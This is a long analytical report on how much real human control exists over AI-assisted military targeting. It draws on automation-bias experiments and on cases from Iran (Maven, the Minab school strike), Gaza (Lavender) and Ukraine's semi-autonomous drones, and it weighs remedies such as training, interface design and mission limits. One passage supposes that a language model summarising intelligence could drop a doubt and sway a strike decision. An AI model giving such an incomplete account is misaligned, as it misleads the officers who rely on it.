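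Students who gave in when the robot disagreed had been less confident in their first answer, rating their confidence at 49 out of 100 on average, compared with 66 for those who stuck to theirs. The students who gave in were no more confident afterwards. They accepted the robot's answer while still doubting it, which suggests that an approval in a targeting log may be weak evidence that the officer was convinced.

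The robot's humanlike appearance had little effect on how often people followed its advice. Students were about equally likely to follow a life-size robot in the room and a projection of it on a screen. In the second experiment, people reversed their answers in 67.9 per cent of disagreements with a humanlike robot, 68.9 per cent with a talking machine that had no human features, and 65.1 per cent with a version of that machine that gave its advice only in a text box. Conversation may make the advice slightly more persuasive.

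The order of events may matter more. In the robot and aircraft experiments, people committed to an answer before they received advice. In the flight simulator, the aid often gave its advice first, and people could follow it without forming their own view. A typical targeting system also presents its recommendation first. Reviewers who see the label "military" along with the photograph may never make the independent judgement that people made in the robot and aircraft experiments, so their error rates could be higher than the cadets' even if they are equally skilled.

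### Do officers trust AI?

Surveys of attitudes give a different impression from these experiments. *AI, trust, and the war room* (Lushenko, 2026) reports an October 2023 survey of officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges. It used a conjoint design, in which respondents judge imaginary systems whose features vary, so that researchers can estimate how much each feature matters. Modern War Institute's *Trust but Verify* describes a conjoint experiment by Lushenko that varied nine attributes of how militaries use the technology, what results it produces and who oversees it.

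The officers trusted AI more in strategic decisions when its purpose was non-lethal, when it was more precise and when people kept some control. International oversight also increased their trust. Lushenko presents these findings as evidence against the claim that service members defer uncritically to machines.

The survey is good evidence that officers hold considered preferences about AI, but weaker evidence about whether they would notice a wrong recommendation, because it asked about trust and did not test them on advice known to be right or wrong. The students in the flight simulator underestimated how reliable their aid was and still followed most of its wrong advice. An officer can likewise hold sensible opinions about AI in general and still accept a bad target when busy.

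### From the laboratory to combat

None of these percentages can be used to estimate how often soldiers approve wrong targets. Some differences between the laboratory and combat would probably make real reviewers more careful. They may have years of experience, several sources of information and colleagues to ask, and they may have to answer for a mistake. Cummings describes a later flight-simulator experiment in which people who had to justify their performance followed less wrong advice and missed fewer unannounced events.

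Other differences could make them less careful. The advice in the robot and aircraft experiments was wrong about half the time, and a military is unlikely to field software that bad. Kahn and colleagues cite a review which found that people make more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate systems than with ones whose accuracy varies. Ullrich, Butz and Diefenbach (2021), in *The Development of Overtrust*, show how this might happen. They asked 110 people to imagine a four-week safari during which a robot fed their cat at home. Each day, participants chose between an enjoyable trip and a dull drive to check on the robot. As it kept working, their trust rose and they checked less often. In the fourth week it failed for three days in a row, and the cat died if the participant didn't check.

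A reviewer who has seen 500 correct recommendations may be in a similar position. Ten or 12 trials are too few to reproduce this experience or the fatigue of a long shift. Holbrook and colleagues acknowledge that their task was not particularly stressful and did not resemble real military procedures.

In both robot experiments, people were less willing to change "ally" to "enemy" than "enemy" to "ally". This suggests some reluctance to kill on a machine's advice, at least in a simulation where the participants were safe. A crew that believes a missile is coming towards it may instead feel pressure to fire. Cummings worries that computer interfaces can act as a "moral buffer" that distances operators from the people they kill and weakens their sense of responsibility.

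The robot and aircraft experiments also leave out the mistakes people make when software fails to alert them to a problem. A program might correctly identify a military truck but fail to flag the family standing next to it. The flight-simulator experiments did measure such mistakes. In the first one, people with the aid missed about 14 times as many of the events it failed to flag as people without it.

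The number of wrong strikes also depends on how many wrong recommendations reach the reviewers and on what their superiors tell them to do. Kahn and colleagues point out that official procedures could require staff to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants. An officer following an order to approve every target above a certain confidence score might approve all 50 wrong ones without any automation bias.

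## How much control do people have in AI-assisted warfare today?

In the wars in Iran, Gaza and Ukraine, armed forces have used AI to recommend targets and steer drones onto them. Officials usually respond to concerns by saying that a person makes the final decision. It is harder to establish whether that person could have decided otherwise, and much of the evidence comes from anonymous officers.

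### Maven and the war in Iran

The US military uses the Maven Smart System, a platform from the software company Palantir, to identify possible targets from satellite, drone and radar data and intelligence reports. Hudson (2026) writes in *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* that the Pentagon gave Maven long-term status in March 2026 and that Maven supported almost all of the 13,500 US strikes in Iran. "Supported" could mean that Maven proposed the target or only that staff used it to look up information, so we can't tell from this figure how many targets AI proposed.

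Large language models, including Anthropic's Claude, also work with Maven, although Claude does not create targets directly, according to Oman Observer's *U.S. at fault in Strike on School in Iran, Preliminary Inquiry Says*. AFP reported in June that the military had also used Grok, a model from one of Elon Musk's companies. A model that summarises reports for an officer can influence a decision without naming a target, for example by leaving out a doubt expressed in one of the reports.

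Before the war, units such as the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps used Maven to do targeting work with only 20 people. Kahn and colleagues report that these units performed about as well as the cell that handled urgent targets during the US invasion of Iraq. That cell needed more than 2,000 support staff. If both groups processed the same number of targets, each person in the smaller group would cover about a hundred times as many, so a target that once received ten hours of staff work would receive six minutes. Software can take over much of that work, and many of the 2,000 probably never judged a target themselves. But the comparison doesn't include how many mistakes each group caught.

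The war with Iran began on 28 February 2026. Bloomberg reported that the United States attacked 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, an average of one every 86 seconds. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that the United States had hit 5,500 by 11 March, and cited five people who said that both the US and Israeli militaries were using Maven. Information reportedly reached senior commanders in minutes, rather than the hours or days it had once taken. US Central Command confirmed that it used advanced AI tools and emphasised that people made the final targeting decisions.

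The rate of one attack every 86 seconds doesn't show how long people had to decide on each one, because different staffs can work on different targets at once and the military had selected many of the opening targets in advance. Planners can examine each target on a prepared list without hurrying, but there is a danger that the list will go out of date.

### The school in Minab

On the first day of the war, a strike hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, southern Iran. Iranian state media reported that 168 children and 14 adults died. *UN mission finds reasonable grounds to believe U.S. committed war crimes* (Lotz, 2026) reports that more than 120 children died.

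Many people suspected that AI had picked the school. US investigators examined whether AI models or other data-processing programs were to blame, according to Oman Observer. But most of what officials have since told journalists concerns an old American intelligence record that listed the building as part of a naval base. In a letter to the defence secretary, Senator Kaine (2026) cited public reporting that an analyst had questioned that listing as early as 2019. The military still kept revalidating the school as a target.

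Software may even have flagged the problem. Cohen's *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* reports that senior commanders bypassed database warnings that information about potential targets was badly out of date. Two of his sources said the commanders did so for "expediency", in a rush to supply targets at the start of the war. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* adds that the alerts were part of the Pentagon's platform for developing targets. If this account is right, the error was closer to disuse, Parasuraman and Riley's term for the neglect of automation, than to automation bias.

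Commanders under pressure might ignore such alerts because an old record can still be right. Most old records of naval bases, for example, probably still describe naval bases. If the platform flags 400 of 1,000 targets as out of date, and an analyst needs half an hour to compare each flagged record with a recent image, the checks would take 200 hours, or one eight-hour shift for 25 analysts. With that many analysts, skipping the checks would save a day at most, provided the images already exist.

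The evidence for each claim about the strike varies in quality:

| Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| The United States carried out the strike | A UN fact-finding mission found "reasonable grounds to believe" it. Cohen's sources say the first stages of a US review indicated the same. |
| The US failed to verify the target properly | The UN mission reached this conclusion without any response from US officials. |
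| The military relied on outdated intelligence | Anonymous officials say so, and President Trump has called it possible. |
| Commanders bypassed warnings | Anonymous sources say so. |
| AI selected the school or endorsed the mistake | Investigators examined whether AI was to blame, but the military had not published their findings by October. |

The US government has not formally admitted responsibility, but Admiral Brad Cooper, who leads Central Command, told a congressional committee in May that the attack "correlated" with a US strike. The UN mission findings that Lotz reports concern the duty to verify a target, which applies whether an analyst or a program proposed it. There is good evidence that human checking failed at Minab, in a campaign that relied heavily on AI, but current evidence does not establish that AI chose the wrong target.

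There were also few people left who might have caught the mistake. A 2022 Pentagon programme had called for planners to map where civilians were in real time and analyse the risks before an attack. *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties* (Allam, 2026) reports that the Trump administration ended the programme in 2025. Current and former officials told Allam that it would almost certainly have reduced civilian harm over the following year. *Pentagon Slashed Civilian Harm Reduction Staff and Is Instead Using AI* (Zhang, 2026) reports that Central Command's team for reducing civilian harm shrank from ten people to one.

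*TARGETING OVERHAUL* (The Yeshiva World, 2026) reports that after the strike, Central Command tightened its targeting procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence. This could help considerably, since a program can compare thousands of records with recent images without the lapses that boredom causes in people. It will help less if the program relies on the same outdated database as the people whose work it checks, or if commanders can still ignore its findings.

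In another American case, checking did prevent a mistake. CNN reported in September that an intelligence report written partly with AI had wrongly claimed that a Chinese ship was carrying material for a nuclear weapons programme. Aircraft were already in the air for an operation to intercept the ship when further investigation showed that the report was inaccurate. An interception at sea allows more time to check intelligence than an opening bombardment of 1,000 targets does.

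### Gospel and Lavender in Gaza

Early in the Gaza war, the Israeli military used two decision-support systems to find targets. Gospel recommends buildings and other structures as targets, and an analyst decides whether to pass each recommendation to forces in the field. Lavender identifies people it links to Hamas and other armed groups.

In April 2024, +972 Magazine and its Hebrew-language partner Local Call published accounts from Israeli intelligence officers who had worked with these systems. They said Lavender had marked about 37,000 people. One officer recalled spending some 20 seconds on each target before approving it, mostly to make sure the target was a man. According to the report, the army knew from checking a sample that about 10 per cent of Lavender's identifications were wrong, and it routinely allowed strikes to kill 5 to 20 civilians for each suspected militant. If the 10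 per cent figure held for the whole list, some 3,700 people were on it by mistake.

The Israeli military denied this account. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of people to attack, and said that analysts had to examine each target independently. It also said that it assessed every strike to limit harm to civilians and had no policy "to kill tens of thousands of people in their homes". Both accounts could be partly right, because an army can require an independent examination that officers in a hurry carry out only briefly.

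Drawing on a later investigation by the journalist Elizabeth Dwoskin, Kahn and colleagues conclude that the claim that reviewers had only seconds to decide was probably incorrect. They argue that the military's use of Lavender reflected the confidence levels that commanders accepted under Israel's rules of engagement. This is a reasonable correction to the idea that a machine ran the campaign, but it doesn't rule out that some officers approved targets in 20 seconds, as one officer said he had done himself.

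An invented example shows how much a threshold matters. Suppose software scores a million adults, 30,000 of whom are fighters. At a strict threshold, it marks half of the fighters and 0.1 per cent of everyone else, while at a looser one it marks 80 per cent and 1 per cent.

| | Fighters marked | Civilians marked | Share of the list that is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict threshold | 15,000 | 970 | 6% |
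| Looser threshold | 24,000 | 9,700 | 29% |
| Names added by loosening it | 9,000 | 8,730 | 49% |

A commander can get a longer list from the same software, but nearly half of the additional names belong to civilians. The average error rate understates this problem because it also counts the strongest matches, which are on the list at either setting. Reviewers used to the strict list might not notice that the new names deserve far more suspicion.

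An army also sets a limit on how many civilians it is willing to kill in a strike, and that limit can matter more than the software's accuracy. The New York Times reported in 2025 that Israel had used an AI tool that analysed phone calls to help locate Ibrahim Biari, a Hamas commander. The strikes that followed killed him and more than 125 civilians. The tool apparently helped find the right man, so a better program or a more sceptical check of his identity would not have saved the civilians.

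Commanders who set such thresholds exercise control, whether or not the results are good. The choice is also easier to trace to a person than a mistake in a 20-second review, as long as the army records who lowered the threshold and why.

### Drones that lose their operators

Both sides in the war in Ukraine jam the radio links between drones and their operators. A small attack drone is especially vulnerable to jamming near its target, where it flies low and may be close to an enemy jammer. Software that takes over for the last part of the flight lets the attack continue without the link.

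In the simplest version, the operator flies the drone by video, finds a target and marks it on the screen. The software stores what the marked object looks like, searches each new video frame for the best match, and steers to keep the match in the centre. If the link fails, the drone continues and explodes on impact. Before the software takes over the steering, the operator has judged what the target is, decided to attack, and accepted that it may be impossible to call the drone back.

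If the operator marks a truck from 500 metres away and the drone flies at 25 metres per second, it arrives 20 seconds later. A family could step out of a doorway in that time, as they could after a soldier fires an ordinary guided missile. The tracking can also fail, for example if a similar truck passes in front of the first one. At 30 frames per second, the software has to find the right match 600 times. If it had a 1 in 10,000 chance of switching to another object in each frame, it would lose the chosen truck in about 6 per cent of attacks. Real errors cluster in smoke and traffic, so a careful operator can lower the risk by choosing when to mark the target.

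More advanced drones leave more of the choice of target to software. On 6 July 2026 a Russian drone attacked a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, in south-eastern Ukraine, and killed three civilians. In Asia Times, the political theorist Elke Schwarz and the legal scholar Jessica Dorsey cite a New York Times report that the Russians had programmed the drone to fly towards the petrol station. As the drone approached, an AI system recognised and chose the exact target, probably propane tanks.

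Schwarz and Dorsey see recent events in Ukraine as evidence of a slide towards weapons without meaningful human control. The petrol station attack is a clear example of software choosing where to strike, but people had picked the station before launch. It was up to the planners to judge whether it was a lawful target and whether civilians would be there. The AI's choice could still have made the attack deadlier, because exploding propane tanks can kill people who would have survived a hit on an empty building.

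In *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push*, Livingstone (2026) reports a Ukrainian drone developer's view that the Minab strike exposed a familiar danger of semi-autonomous warfare. For both the drone at the petrol station and the missiles in Iran, people chose the destination in advance, and any later change on the ground went unnoticed or made no difference. An operator who marks a truck 20 seconds before impact has much more recent information.

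It is uncertain how common these attacks are in late 2026. The same model of drone can fly with or without the guidance software, and it may be impossible to tell from a burnt wreck whether a person or the software was steering. Neither army has much reason to publish figures that would help the other. The number of drones fitted with the software would also overstate its use, because an operator whose link holds can steer all the way to the target. Both armies also fly drones controlled through a thin trailing optical fibre, which radio jammers can't disrupt, so jamming doesn't always force an army to give up control. However, the fibre limits a drone's range and can snag.

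### Three reviewers and 300 recommendations

Unlike the drone operator, a reviewer of targeting recommendations may see only what the system supplies about the target. Suppose a headquarters receives 300 recommendations a day and has three reviewers, each working an eight-hour shift. Together they have 1,440 minutes, or 4.8 minutes for each recommendation. An hour per shift for breaks and handovers reduces this to 4.2 minutes, which must include any time spent checking a second source.

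Suppose a proper check takes 20 minutes, because the reviewer has to find a recent image, look up the age of the record and ask another unit what it knows. The three reviewers could then do 63 proper checks a day. To check all 300, the headquarters would need 15 reviewers.

The three might instead check 50 recommendations properly and spend a minute on each of the other 250. If 5 per cent of the recommendations are wrong, there are 15 errors a day. Suppose a proper check catches 80 per cent of errors and a quick look catches 10 per cent. If the reviewers choose at random which recommendations to check properly, they catch about three of the 15 errors and approve the other 12. They would do better if the software flagged doubtful recommendations, but the most dangerous errors often look normal.

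Averages also overstate how much time reviewers have in busy periods. If shifts run back to back so that somebody is always on duty, only one person is reviewing at a time. When 100 recommendations arrive within an hour during an offensive, that person has 36 seconds for each. The officer in Gaza who described taking 20 seconds would have finished a day's share of 100 in about 33 minutes. At that speed, the length of the shift isn't what limits the time spent on each recommendation, and the reviewer is either satisfied with very little evidence or under pressure to accept it.

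More time for review helps only if reviewers have information that could reveal a mistake. A reviewer who spent five hours studying the record for Minab would still have read that the building belonged to a naval base, while a recent satellite image might have raised doubts within a minute. A second source is also worth much less if it copies the first, as when a language model's new summary repeats an old database entry.

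The reviewer must also be free to refuse. Suppose approving a target takes one click, while rejecting it requires a written explanation that takes ten minutes. A team that rejects 30 of the 300 targets spends 300 minutes on these explanations, almost a quarter of its working time, leaving less time to review the others. The team can save that time by approving doubtful cases. Superiors who count approved targets but not prevented mistakes add to the pressure to approve.

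A right to object may not be enough either. The analyst reportedly raised doubts about the Minab record in 2019, but the school stayed on the list. Kaine asked the Pentagon what formal procedures exist for reviewing a target after someone raises a concern. If an objection can't remove a target or at least suspend it, the analyst is only advising whoever makes the decision.

An approval is a decision if the reviewer would probably have refused had the facts been different. The officer at the headquarters can meet this test for the 50 recommendations she and her colleagues examine properly, as long as their refusals take effect. They would have approved most of the other 250 whether the target was a school or a barracks.

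### What secrecy hides

Nobody outside the armed forces can apply this test to Maven or Lavender with much confidence. Doing so requires knowing how many recommendations each reviewer handles and rejects, how long each review takes and what evidence the reviewer sees, and militaries have published little of this information.

Even a rejection rate would be hard to interpret on its own. Suppose reviewers approve 990 of 1,000 recommendations. If ten of the 1,000 were wrong, the reviewers may have caught every error, but if 100 were wrong, they approved at least 90 bad recommendations. To find out which happened, somebody has to investigate a sample of the approved targets after the strikes, including strikes that caused no scandal.

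The United States has a procedure for part of this work, but did not complete it for Minab. After a notable strike, analysts normally conduct a third and final stage of damage assessment, in which they review all the relevant imagery and intelligence. Cohen's sources said that nobody had ordered this stage by early July and that Central Command had "locked down" the information from interviews with the service members involved. Commanders who were still launching strikes could have used that information to avoid similar mistakes. A US official said instead that an independent investigation was meant to replace the third stage and that the delay came from failures going back years.

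Investigators submitted their findings to Central Command in April. In October, Bloomberg reported that top Pentagon officials intended to withhold the report until after the November midterm elections (DeCamp, 2026, *Pentagon Plans To Withhold Report on Minab School Massacre Past Midterms*). On 17 November, Amann and Dannenbaum (2026) assessed the strike's legality from the available evidence in *The U.S. Strike on Minab’s Shajareh Tayyebeh Elementary School*.

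Militaries have good reasons to keep some details secret. An enemy who knew which features raise a target's score, or how old an image can be before analysts replace it, could hide more easily. But an enemy would gain little from knowing how many minutes a reviewer has, or what share of recommendations reviewers rejected last year. About two dozen Democratic senators asked the Pentagon for an unclassified account of what went wrong at Minab, and such an account could leave out the sensitive details. Without such accounts, the public learns about human control mainly from leaks and from strikes deadly enough to draw wide attention.

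## Can design and training improve human control?

Ordering people to watch an automated system more closely does little good, so researchers have tried changing how operators train and what they see on their screens. *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration* (Romeo and Conti, 2025) reviewed 35 experimental studies of people working with automated advice, with 19,774 participants. Eleven of the studies came from healthcare and only five from national security, so some of the best evidence on correcting automation bias concerns doctors reading scans.

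### Practising with a system that is wrong

Operators can learn to doubt a system by seeing it fail. In an exercise, instructors might show a Patriot crew a false missile track, or a targeting officer a bus labelled "military truck", and afterwards explain which clues revealed the error. Hawley recommends hands-on training with "tough cases" that stretch the crew's understanding of the system. Before 2003 the US Army relied heavily on what its own board of inquiry criticised as "rote drills", and it considered a crew ready for duty if they could complete the drills. Hawley argues that such training makes people brittle in the same way as the software.

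A study of mammograms shows how easily people learn to trust a system too much. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with advice that they believed came from a new AI product. The advice was right for the first ten, which established its credibility, and wrong for 12 of the other 40. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7 per cent of mammograms correctly when the advice was right and 19.8 per cent when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, accuracy fell from 82.3 to 45.5 per cent. Expertise helped a good deal, but wrong advice still misled many of the experts. A military that introduces new software with a series of successful demonstrations may lead its operators to trust the software too much in the same way.

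Romeo and Conti describe an experiment in which people who saw a system's weaknesses first made fewer errors than those who saw its strengths first, but then underestimated what it could do. In another, 93 people chose between job candidates with AI help. They checked its recommendations more thoroughly when warned that it could be wrong, but stressing their responsibility had no significant effect. The finding about responsibility seems to conflict with the flight-simulator experiment, in which people who had to justify their performance made fewer errors. Requiring people to justify their performance may work better than reminding them that they are responsible.

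None of these experiments tested whether staged failures improve soldiers' decisions months later. A medical article, *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis*, only proposes simulations with deliberately wrong AI advice. The West Point cadets followed wrong advice less often than the public did, but their training may not have been the reason.

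Staged failures can also make crews trust a system too little. A system might fail once in 1,000 uses in the field but once in four in an exercise, because the crew would otherwise get no practice with failures. A crew that goes to war expecting one failure in four will reject a lot of good advice. Instructors therefore need to teach the conditions in which the system fails, such as radar interference, and tell crews how rare those conditions are.

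### Judging before seeing the advice

Cognitive forcing designs interrupt people so that they don't accept advice without thinking. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three such designs in an online experiment with 199 people. Participants looked at photographs of meals and had to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. A simulated AI misidentified that ingredient in a quarter of the questions. Some participants saw its advice and explanation immediately. With cognitive forcing, participants had to answer first, wait 30 seconds or click a button before seeing the advice, depending on the design.

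| Participants who picked the right ingredient to replace | No AI | Advice shown immediately | Cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| When the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| When the AI was right (estimate) | 40% | 72% | 67% |
| All questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |

The estimates are calculated from the other two rows. With immediate advice, for example, the calculation is (56 − 0.25 × 8) / 0.75 = 72. Forcing reduced the share of wrong advice that people followed from 64 to 48 per cent, but on questions where the advice was wrong, they still did much worse than people without AI. They also seem to have made less use of correct advice. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) notes the same side effect.

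In this experiment the gains and losses almost cancelled out. But if targeting software were wrong in 50 of 1,000 recommendations, operators with the same rates would make about ten more correct decisions on the 50 wrong recommendations and about 48 fewer on the 950 correct ones. An army that could wait until tomorrow to strike a bridge might be willing to accept this trade-off to avoid hitting civilians. A ship's crew would be less willing if the 48 mistakes included failures to shoot down real missiles.

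Results from other settings are mixed. In a study of psychiatric judgements about the risk of violence, cited in *AI Watchdog* (2026), three forcing designs failed to reduce bias among 373 participants. In a medical study in Romeo and Conti's review, doctors who saw the AI's advice first were more accurate overall but more easily misled when it was wrong. Doctors who made their own judgement first sometimes stuck to it too firmly or trusted the AI too much after it agreed with them.

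People also dislike being slowed down. In Buçinca and colleagues' study, participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that most reduced overreliance. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) warns that too much disruption can add to mental load and reduce performance. Officers who find a safeguard irritating may look for ways around it.

Holland Michel proposes a lock that blocks approval until the operator has checked another source for civilians. This works differently because it adds information. Thinking harder about a misleading photograph may not reveal the mistake, but a second image might. If the interface only requires the operator to tick a box saying "checked", though, it provides no second source. A lock that automatically opened a recent image would be harder to evade.

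### Confidence scores and explanations

Software can display its confidence in each recommendation, so that people spend their time on the doubtful ones. Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft (2024), in *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, had 131 students choose between two uncrewed vehicles for each of 200 missions. An aid recommended a vehicle each time and was right 75 per cent of the time. About half of the students also saw whether the aid was "highly" or "somewhat" confident. It was right 90 per cent of the time when highly confident and 60 per cent when somewhat confident.

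The students responded to these labels, rejecting 74 per cent of wrong advice labelled somewhat confident and 64 per cent of wrong advice labelled highly confident. Overall, however, students with the labels rejected 72 per cent of wrong advice, compared with 73 per cent for students without them. The labels showed how often the aid erred in such cases, but not whether it was wrong this time. Tatasciore and colleagues also describe an earlier study of pilots who received advice about ice on their aircraft. Confidence information made the pilots less prone to automation bias, but many rejected all low-confidence advice, even when it was correct.

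Confidence scores are most likely to help when people have knowledge the software lacks. *Referential Uncertainty in Human--AI Collaboration* (2026) cites a study in which scores did not improve decisions, because people struggled with the same cases as the AI. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) cites medical research in which such information improved diagnoses. It also notes that neural networks' confidence is often a poor guide to their accuracy, so a military would have to test the scores before relying on them.

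Showing a language model's uncertainty can discourage people from checking its answers. In an experiment reported in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026), marking uncertainty word by word made people agree with the AI more without making them better at finding its errors. Another format led people to click on fewer links and do fewer web searches, apparently because they relied on the AI's stated uncertainty.

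Explanations have a similar weakness. Tatasciore and colleagues also varied how much of the aid's reasoning students could see. The fuller display included graphs of how the aid had scored each vehicle, with a symbol for every factor it had considered, such as rain. If the aid overlooked a factor, its symbol was missing, so an attentive student could find the mistake. With this display, students accepted 91 per cent of correct advice, compared with 86 per cent with the simpler display. They also decided about a second faster and trusted the aid more. But they rejected 73 per cent of wrong advice, compared with 72 per cent with the simpler display. A military using such a display for targeting might strike more valid targets without catching any more mistakes.

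Letting operators decide when to see the details doesn't seem to solve this. *Adaptable Automation Transparency* (Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues, 2025) reports a later study of the same task, in which students chose the fuller display on 41 per cent of missions, with no gain in accuracy. They didn't choose it more often when a mistake would cost them more money.

Explanations can also make people more confident without making them more accurate. In an experiment in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), participants got 37.0 per cent of answers right on their own, 49.8 per cent after seeing the AI's answer and 48.8 per cent after seeing an explanation as well, while their confidence rose. They could have scored about 76 per cent by always following the AI, so the explanation didn't help them recognise good advice. Romeo and Conti report that, in a study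 of 92 radiologists, heat maps helped only when the AI was right. When it was wrong, the maps made the radiologists more likely to find disease that wasn't there, probably by drawing attention to the highlighted areas.

*AI Watchdog* cites five studies, with 731 participants, which suggest that explanations reduce overreliance only when checking the AI's answer takes less effort than solving the problem independently. A heat map of a vehicle probably fails this test, because the reviewer still has to identify the vehicle. A dated satellite photograph next to an old database record might pass it, because a reviewer can quickly see that a playground has replaced a barracks.

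### Correcting the system without switching it off

An operator who suspects a mistake during an attack may only be able to let the system continue or shut it down and lose its protection. Hawley argues that automated weapons need "decision leverage points", where people can influence an engagement while the rest of the system keeps working. For example, a crew might hold fire on one doubtful track while the computer continues to engage others, or require consent for any target near an air corridor.

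Putting the Patriot launchers on standby in 2003 was a crude version of this, because it delayed every shot and gave the officer no way to single out the track he might have doubted. A better control would have let him hold fire on individual targets.

A tired operator can also forget or misunderstand each additional control, as the officer's order showed. Hawley says there are few firm rules for good designs, so engineers have to try out prototypes with expert operators. The Pentagon's usual process makes this difficult because it fixes detailed requirements at the start and leaves most serious evaluation until development is nearly complete, when there is little time or money for redesign. Hawley's evidence for leverage points is his long experience with one weapon, and controlled comparisons would make it much stronger.

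### Limits set before launch

A commander can also reduce the number of decisions a supervisor has to make during an attack. Suppose an army sends six loitering munitions to search 100 square kilometres for military vehicles. Each square kilometre contains two civilian vehicles at the start, and another enters every hour. One supervisor sees every vehicle the munitions examine and can abort any attack. The software mistakes one civilian vehicle in 100 for some type of military vehicle, but only one in 400 for a howitzer.

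| | Wide mission | Narrow mission |
|---|---|---|
| Permitted targets | Any military vehicle | Howitzers |
| Area | 100 km² | 4 km² |
| Duration | 2 hours | 15 minutes |
| Maximum number of attacks | 6 | 1 |
| Civilian vehicles to watch | 400 | 9 |
| Average time for each | 18 seconds | 100 seconds |
| Expected misidentifications | 4 | 0.02 |

On the narrow mission, the supervisor has more than five times as long for each vehicle and finishes before the half-hour mark, after which people in vigilance experiments detect fewer signals. Allowing only one attack lets someone investigate a mistake before the army launches another munition, though it doesn't make that attack more accurate.

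A narrow mission will miss some targets. A howitzer driving at 30 km/h can get from the middle of the square to its edge in two minutes. The commander could cover the whole area with 25 narrow missions, but the supervisors would have to watch 225 vehicles in all. If the commander approved all 25 missions at once without looking at each square, much of the benefit would disappear.

No limit of this kind prevents the munition from hitting one of the nine civilian vehicles, or howitzer crews trying to surrender. Limits also can't correct a false belief about the target. The school in Minab was a fixed building at a known location, so a strict limit on area or duration would not have protected it. Limits on target type can fail too, since the Patriot battery that shot down the F-18 was in its automatic mode for ballistic missiles.

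Limits on autonomous weapons work best where there is little to hit besides the target. In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026) accepts that autonomous weapons may work at high altitude or over open ocean, but opposes them in close ground combat, where he thinks AI cannot replace human judgement. He led a US Army Ranger platoon in Afghanistan in 2009, when radio intercepts, his snipers and his machine-gun team all indicated the same enemy position. He authorised them to fire, but the location was wrong and two Rangers were wounded. His experience is a good reason to keep autonomous weapons out of confusing places, but it also shows how badly human judgement can fail there.

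### Handlers for opaque systems

Wood develops the comparison between AI and military dogs into a proposal called "humans-as-handlers". A dog's handler works with it throughout its training, so Wood wants the soldiers who will use an opaque system to join developers in training it. They would study its training data, watch it make mistakes and try to trick it. In the field, an officer could order a mission, but the handler would judge whether the system could carry it out lawfully and would have to stop it if not. The handler would answer for the results, help technicians investigate failures and have a say in any retraining.

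This proposal is a sensible response to operators knowing nothing about their software's weaknesses. A soldier who has fooled a classifier with netting knows better when to doubt it than one who has only read its average accuracy. But Wood presents the proposal as a sketch and has no trial showing that handlers make better decisions.

Wood also recognises that the comparison has limits. One error can spread to many machines through a network, and AI fails because of bad data or electronic attack, not fear. Soldiers may also become too attached to their machines. Wood cites a report of a bomb-disposal soldier who ran 164 feet under machine-gun fire to retrieve a damaged robot. Handlers might avoid this by getting used to a particular AI program that can be installed in many drones, so that they can sacrifice a drone without losing the program.

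A handler's intuition depends on feedback, which war may not provide. A dog handler soon sees whether the dog has bitten the wrong person, but an officer who approves distant targets may never learn which strikes were mistakes. Handlers also need real authority to refuse a mission, because otherwise their main role under the proposal would be to take the blame.

### Organisations that expect failure

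Even a good handler can't do much in a unit that punishes people for voicing doubts. Hawley therefore takes as his model the high-reliability organisations described by the researchers Karl Weick and Kathleen Sutcliffe, such as air traffic control centres, aircraft carriers and submarines. People in them practise what he calls "intelligent wariness", noticing small errors and correcting them before they cause accidents.

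In 2017 Hawley judged that Patriot units had never met this standard. Before 2003 the Army demanded unquestioning trust, which is close to the opposite of wariness, and it did not change its approach after seeing similar incidents in its own tests. Rote drills and frequent job changes also kept crews from gaining enough expertise.

Copying the way a carrier's flight deck operates would not be easy. Hawley notes that several of these organisations had to create their own subcultures, which often put them at odds with their parent organisations. Flight-deck crews also get constant practice launching and recovering aircraft and quickly see the results, whereas a Patriot battery may go years without firing at a real target. Even a carrier with a reputation for reliability may have unreliable ships around it, as the USS Gettysburg showed when it attacked its own carrier's jets.

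### Short deadlines, staff turnover and pressure for speed

Remedies that require thought during an attack are the first to fail when time is short. In *Can increased automation transparency mitigate the effects of time pressure*, Tatasciore and Loft report an experiment in which people used an aid less accurately when they had 12 seconds to decide instead of 25. Fuller explanations improved accuracy but did not cancel out the harm from time pressure. A ship's crew with 17 seconds can't use an interface that withholds advice for 30 seconds. The crew has to rely on limits that a commander set in advance, practised skills and controls simple enough to use immediately.

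Staff turnover mainly undermines training and the handler approach. Suppose operators need 12 months to become proficient and move to another job after 18. If they arrive and leave at a steady rate, only a third are proficient at any time. Extending the posting to 36 months would raise the share to two-thirds without any change to the course. Retraining the software has a similar effect to turnover, because operators have to learn its weaknesses again. Limits on area and duration are less affected by turnover because a new commander can read them, but the commander still needs to understand the reasons for them.

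Pressure for speed can defeat almost any safeguard that superiors allow people to skip, as commanders reportedly did with the warnings before the Minab strike. A headquarters could reduce this pressure by accepting only as many recommendations as its reviewers can check. In the earlier example, the software would send the three reviewers 63 a day instead of 300. Commanders who wanted more targets would have to provide more reviewers, or openly lower the standard of checking and take responsibility for it.

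## What do laws and military rules require?

A headquarters that checks targets less carefully so that it can approve more of them may be breaking the law, even if no superior objects. International humanitarian law applies to every attack, whatever weapon or software the attacker uses. Most of its detailed rules on attacks are in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 supplement to the Geneva Conventions. The United States and Israel have not ratified the Protocol, but its basic rules on attacks bind them as customary law, which develops from practices that states accept as law.

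### What an attacker must do

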